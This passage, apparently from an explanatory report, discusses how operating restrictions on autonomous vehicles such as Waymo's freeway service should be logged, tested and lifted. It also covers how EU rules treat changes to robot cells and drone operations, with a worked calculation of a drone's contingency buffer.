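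During a restriction, some passengers will switch to taxis with human drivers. If Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes held for freeway trips, those passengers would be more than five times as likely to be in an injury crash. The figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it may well not hold on freeways. The possible added risk is still the best argument against leaving a restriction in place longer than the repair requires.

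Narrowing the envelope seems to work as a permanent remedy only if the hazard stays outside the new boundary. The shuttle can permanently exclude snow because the team can anticipate it and keep the shuttle in the depot. Floods and closed lanes can appear on a road that was clear an hour earlier, so a vehicle also has to recognise them and stop. A restriction can make such encounters rarer while engineers fix how the vehicle responds, but they still need to make that fix.

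### Records and proof before restoring

A restriction should have an expiry date and a named owner. Otherwise the shuttles may still avoid a street three years later because of a burst pipe that nobody remembers. Each entry in the change log should also give the reason for the restriction, the person who decided on it, the exact places and times it covers, and the test results that would justify lifting it.

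The log has to record which software, map and envelope version each vehicle has at every moment. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June but did not finish updating its fleet until 29 June. An investigator examining a car's entry into a work zone on 27 June would need to know whether that car had the new software.

US crash reports have a "Within ODD" field, which records whether the vehicle was inside its operating envelope and helps narrow down the cause. The field is marked "Yes" in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report on a Waymo freeway crash in clear weather. If a crash happens outside the envelope, the monitors or the fallback have failed. If it happens inside, the vehicle may have a defect, the envelope may be too wide, or another driver may have caused the crash.

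The most useful warning signs come before any crash. For the shuttle, they would include entries into closed streets, stops that left less than 2 m of clearance, a rise in requests to remote operators, and complaints from passengers. One Waymo passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up in a work zone in May with police behind it. Counts of takeovers by safety drivers, which California publishes every year (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million*, 2026), are less useful for a driverless service because its cars have no driver to take over.

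Before lifting a restriction, the team should run the repaired software on recordings of every past incident. Passing this test is not enough, because engineers have usually tuned the repair to those recordings. The team also needs to test variants of the incidents, as the Phoenix and Bay Area entries show. A vehicle might reach a closure by a ramp, from the next lane, or behind a lorry that hides the cones. The other evidence needed is the same as for any release, and a sensible return to service would begin with a few vehicles on one stretch of road.

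NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports on a recall and then three annual ones. This keeps the recall on record for years, but it is too slow to catch a failed repair promptly. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in 37 days, which is less than half the time between quarterly reports.

### Robot cells and drones

Rules for factory machines and drones require more of the assessment before a change. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a software or mechanical change that the manufacturer did not foresee can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the example cell's owner swaps its fast sensor for the slower learned detector, the arm needs a longer separation distance, and someone has to repeat the risk assessment before the arm runs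 again.

A drone operator in the EU needs an updated authorisation before making a significant change to the operation or its safety measures. Suppose the operator in FOCA's example wants to fly at 15 m/s instead of 10. The reaction distance grows from 10 to 15 m and the braking distance from 5.1 to 11.5 m, so the contingency volume widens from 22.1 to 33.5 m on each side. The ground-risk buffer moves outwards by more than 11 m. If it now reaches a row of houses, the stricter assessment for populated areas applies.
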